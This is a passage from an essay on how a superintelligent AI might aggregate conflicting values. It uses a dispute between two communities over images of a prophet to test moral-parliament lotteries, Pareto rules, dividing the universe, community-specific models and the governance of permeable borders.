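A 0.1% minority that wants punishment has about as much influence as a 10% minority that wants only a ban. If 1% want punishment, B's delegates would accept a complete ban to avoid the risk of punishment. This deal would also require those who want punishment to prefer a certain ban to a small chance of getting everything they want, and many of them might.

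So the woman in A who wants B to stop for B's own good might get only a small reduction, which does little for her if she wants no image to exist at all. A neighbour who wants the painters tortured might get the whole ban, in which case the woman would get the result she wanted because of a motive she might find appalling.

Cederborg makes a similar point with two animal rights campaigners. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says he does too, but he really wants other people to have the right morality, and he would want them punished if they still ate meat after learning all the facts. Nobody could tell the two apart in a political debate, but Jeff would have much more power than Todd in this parliament.

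The lottery can also turn potential victims against one another. In another of Cederborg's examples, fanatics agree to spare heretics who convert. The delegates of these heretics save themselves by voting for a plan that punishes those who refuse. In B, painters willing to give up the images could protect themselves by voting to punish painters who weren't.

### Attempts to repair the parliament

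One reply to Cederborg is that there may be a limit to how bad any outcome can be for a person. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the lottery in Yudkowsky's example would be worth 0.98 to ordinary people, and the fanatical 1% could demand only about 2% of the future. This reply works only if the limit is low enough, and Cederborg thinks a clever AI could devise something far worse than any human could imagine. The fanatics could then offer a lesser but still dreadful punishment, and the other delegates would accept it to avoid risking the greater one.

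Another repair allows the delegates to choose only Pareto improvements, which here means actions that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a superintelligent AI. This rules out torturing the painters or banning their images without compensation, but A could still get a ban if B agreed to accept compensation for it.

Cederborg objects that there may be no such actions to choose from. He imagines Bob, who believes that anything as powerful as this AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, even if he would live well under it. Dave is a heretic who refuses to be punished. Whatever the AI does, one of them will think the world is worse than it would have been without the AI. If even two people among billions disagree in this way, the delegates have no actions to vote on.

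Bob's objection shows how a powerful AI could add to A's complaint. B would make images even without the AI, so merely allowing them does not increase their number. But if the AI could stop every image and chooses not to, A's members may hold it responsible for them. A would then condemn the AI's own restraint, and no division of territory between A and B would change that.

This objection prevents a Pareto improvement only if nothing can outweigh it. If a member of A gains 10 from the AI's medicine and wealth and loses 2 because the AI tolerates the images, the member is still better off by 8. A member who would refuse any benefit, as the moral absolutists in the surveys by Ginges and colleagues said they would, could block the plan. Respondents give up nothing by saying this in a survey, so some may not mean it, but under the Pareto rule one member who did would be enough to block the plan.

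People can block each other in this way without hostility. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple with those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Hardly anyone else would mind either project. But if each man would rather have no AI than one that fails in what he sees as its duty, the AI can't satisfy both, because the same stones can't be used for both temples.

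Instead of using bargaining, designers could add up everyone's ratings of each possible future. They would first have to put the ratings on a common scale. One method rescales each person's ratings to a variance of 1, so that everyone's ratings are equally spread out across the possible futures. Suppose a member of A rates futures without images 1 and all others 0. If half of the possible futures contain no images, the gap between her two ratings is 2 after rescaling. If only one in 10,000 contains none, the gap is 100.

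A's wish would count for 50 times as much in the second case, although she cares no more about the images than before. The method gives more weight to people whose demands few possible futures can satisfy. In Cederborg's extreme case, someone who accepts exactly one future and considers all the others equally bad could outvote billions of people. The result also depends on how designers list the possible futures. If they divide the futures that contain images into finer categories, the futures without images make up a smaller share of the list and A's wish gains weight.

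Cederborg's own proposed fix changes which wishes the AI considers. Under his rule, a wish about any person counts only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. A wish to torture B's painters fails both tests, so nobody could use it in the lottery. Cederborg thinks the result would no longer be an AI that does what a group wants, because the group would lose much of its power over what happens to each member.

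A's wish for a ban is harder to classify. The painters wouldn't approve of it, but the woman in A believes the images harm their souls. Her wish counts if the AI accepts her idea of well-being. If the AI uses the painters' idea instead, it excludes her wish and takes their side in a religious dispute. Another member of A might say that his wish is about the prophet, not the painters. Intef's wish is about stones, so a rule for wishes about people wouldn't cover it. Designers could extend the rule to any wish that would restrict someone's conduct, but it would then also cover E's wish to stop D's owners from keeping slaves, unless the designers counted that wish as concern for the slaves' well-being.

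### Dividing the universe

A parliament tries to agree on what happens everywhere. Other proposals divide the universe, which might have room for nearly everyone, among people with different values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, take all the other galaxies they can reach. Each side would get a future it considered close to the best possible. A small minority might get this through trade, because it would value things the majority hardly wanted.

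The essay also explains when trade achieves little. Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Although Annie's values are more like Bob's, she probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia. Similarly, A might find it easier to deal with a community that has no religion than with a rival faith. People without a religion might consider pictures of the prophet trivial and give them up for a modest payment, while a rival faith might consider the pictures sacred.

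Having more territory would not let A stop B from making the images, but A could offer B some of that territory in exchange for stopping. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make such trades easier by enforcing contracts that neither side could break. A would then no longer have to fear that B would secretly go back to making images, which is one of the obstacles to moral trade.

The same ability to make binding commitments would make threats more effective, including threats to make images unless A pays. Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it took only a small fraction of resources. Forethought is also unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

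A would be an easy target, because a machine could print a billion images of the prophet with few resources. If A's members think that each image adds to the desecration and that nothing good can make up for it, a single hostile group could ruin the future for them. A law against threats would protect A from this group, but A would still have to tolerate images from B, which makes them because it wants to and not as a threat.

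The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar division in more detail. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children and enjoying weekends, from exotic ones, such as maximizing total well-being across the universe. Mundane values mainly concern the Earth and the near future, so a small part of the universe can satisfy them. Exotic values concern quantities, so distant galaxies suit them just as well as nearby ones. The region around Earth would go to mundane values, and regions farther out would go to increasingly exotic ones.

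The essay shows the gain with a simple bargaining model. People with mundane values score 100 for controlling all nearby resources and 1 for controlling all distant ones. People with exotic values score the reverse. Each side gets 50.5 if they split both kinds equally, but 100 if each takes the kind it prefers.

To add A's wish to this model, suppose A has mundane values and also loses 20 because people in the distant galaxies make images of its prophet. If they would make the images under either division, the exchange raises A's score from 30.5 to 80. A gains 49.5, as before, but still loses 20 because of the images. A could ask for a ban in the distant galaxies as part of what it gets for its share of them. If the people there only want to create as much happiness as possible, they may have no use for the images and agree readily. B's painters next door would want more in return for a ban,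 because they want to make the images.

*Stratified Utopia* treats holy places as evidence that the division could work. Believers care about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges itself, not a copy in another galaxy, so they have no reason to compete for distant resources. This attachment to particular places makes conflict with utilitarians less likely, but it worsens conflict between believers, because two faiths may want the same site. The essay's author later conceded this problem in a reply to a critic. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Either result violates the essay's Nothing-To-Mourn Principle, which holds that nobody should have to mourn the loss of something in the best future.

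The critic also worried more generally that some people's ideal worlds are disasters for others. The author admitted having no good answer for someone whose only wish was that there be no suffering on Earth, but thought such values were rare. A's wish is similar in that a single event can frustrate it, and the protests against Qur'an burnings in Scandinavia suggest that wishes like A's are less unusual than the author's example. The essay gives the kind of future it describes a probability of only about 5%, the product of rough guesses for four conditions: that resources go to those who value them most (75%), that both kinds of values have similar influence (50%), that they still want different things (45%) and that the division lasts (30%).

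*Stratified Utopia* also proposes firewalls that stop information from travelling inward, so that people in the inner regions don't know about the outer ones. A firewall would satisfy an exposure concern better than distance alone, because it would block even rumours. But like any remedy that relies on ignorance, it would leave a conduct-anywhere concern unmet. And if A's members had agreed to the firewall beforehand, they would have known what it might hide.

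The firewall would also reduce the number of members A loses, since people rarely leave for a place they have never heard of, but the right to leave would mean little to those who stayed. The essay tries to make up for this after death. Those who would agree on reflection could move to an outer region when they died, while those who believed that death should be final would stay dead. A community that condemns apostasy might consider this worse than emigration, since the AI would be offering its dead another afterlife.

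### Rules above the communities

AI systems that serve particular communities would not require a divided universe. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) gives a formal argument for building them. It covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers have to combine judgments from many people who disagree, which is a problem of social choice. Mishra applies impossibility theorems by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen and concludes that no single voting rule can align a model with everyone democratically, and that any attempt to align it with everyone's values will violate some individual's private ethical preferences.

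Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users. A's model would then refuse to draw the prophet, and B's model would draw him on request. This removes the conflict over what a single model should do, but Sen's theorem also applies to groups that care about each other's conduct. A would still object to the pictures that B's model draws, and would now have no say in how developers train that model.

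Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for local norms on different grounds in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked long enough under ideal conditions. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and want AI systems to help manage it. Their framework has four principles: AI systems should take account of context, communities should be able to adapt them, the systems should keep adjusting as norms change, and many overlapping authorities should govern them.

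Under these principles, an assistant used in A's schools would follow A's rule about images, and one used in B's galleries would follow B's. Cases are harder where the contexts overlap. An art history student in A might ask for a picture from B, or a company that serves both communities might have only one image library. Overlapping authorities could negotiate rules for such cases and revise them when they caused trouble. They could handle exposure this way, and perhaps travellers and emigrants. The principles would not require B to give up its images at home.

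Leibo and colleagues also distinguish thin morality, which applies across cultures, from the thick morality of a particular culture. They think people find it very hard to tell the two apart from inside their own culture, because trivial and important rules feel the same and people punish violations of both. This makes it difficult to write rules for everyone, since A's members may sincerely consider the ban on images part of thin morality, and B's may think the same of freedom of expression. Designers of CEV also belong to a culture, so they face the same difficulty when they try to measure where values cohere. So does any authority that tries to keep peace between A and B, because it has to treat some rules as common to both.

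The blogger Scott Alexander is more specific about the common rules in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a large group of islands where anyone can found a community with its own way of life. A central government stops communities from attacking one another and handles harms that cross between them, such as pollution. It also protects them from unwanted media, so A could demand that B not broadcast images into its territory. The government makes sure that children learn about other communities and can leave.

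These rules protect A from exposure, but the rule about children conflicts with some membership concerns, as it does in Nozick's framework. Alexander's government can't give up the rule without letting communities trap people born into them.

The rule on broadcasts also leaves open how thoroughly a community may seal itself off. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines this problem for a world with advanced AI. It classifies possible futures by cultural integrity, meaning how well communities preserve their ways of life when children grow up and newcomers arrive, and permeability, meaning how easily people and ideas cross between communities.

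| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| High integrity | Sealed communities that nobody can leave | Distinct communities with movement between them, the outcome Ramsahoye prefers |
| Low integrity | Communities that have lost their identities and can't renew them | One culture replaces all the others |

AI could push the world toward any of these outcomes. A strong state might use personalised propaganda to spread its values. Others might respond with AI filters that screen every incoming message, and eventually with techniques for producing citizens who never want to leave. Such techniques would satisfy a community that condemned desertion, but only by making its members unable to consider leaving.

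With lower permeability, A sees fewer of B's images and loses fewer members. Ramsahoye gives a reason not to lower permeability too far. He counts the burning of widows in India, which the British East India Company banned, among the moral catastrophes that contact between cultures ended. Sealed communities could have preserved the practice. The barrier that keeps B's images out of A would also keep E from learning about D's slaves, so E could not help them even if the rules allowed it.

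His preferred world keeps borders open enough for people to move and for moral ideas to spread, but closed enough to prevent a hostile takeover. In such a world, A would see some images and lose some of its young people. How many would depend on how open the borders were, and A and B would disagree about that too. The article proposes to handle such questions through an "Internet Government", a virtual moral parliament in which AI representatives speak for cultures. Its designers would have to decide what happens when the representatives can't agree. If they chose a lottery, the cultures that most wanted to hurt the others would again have the strongest position.
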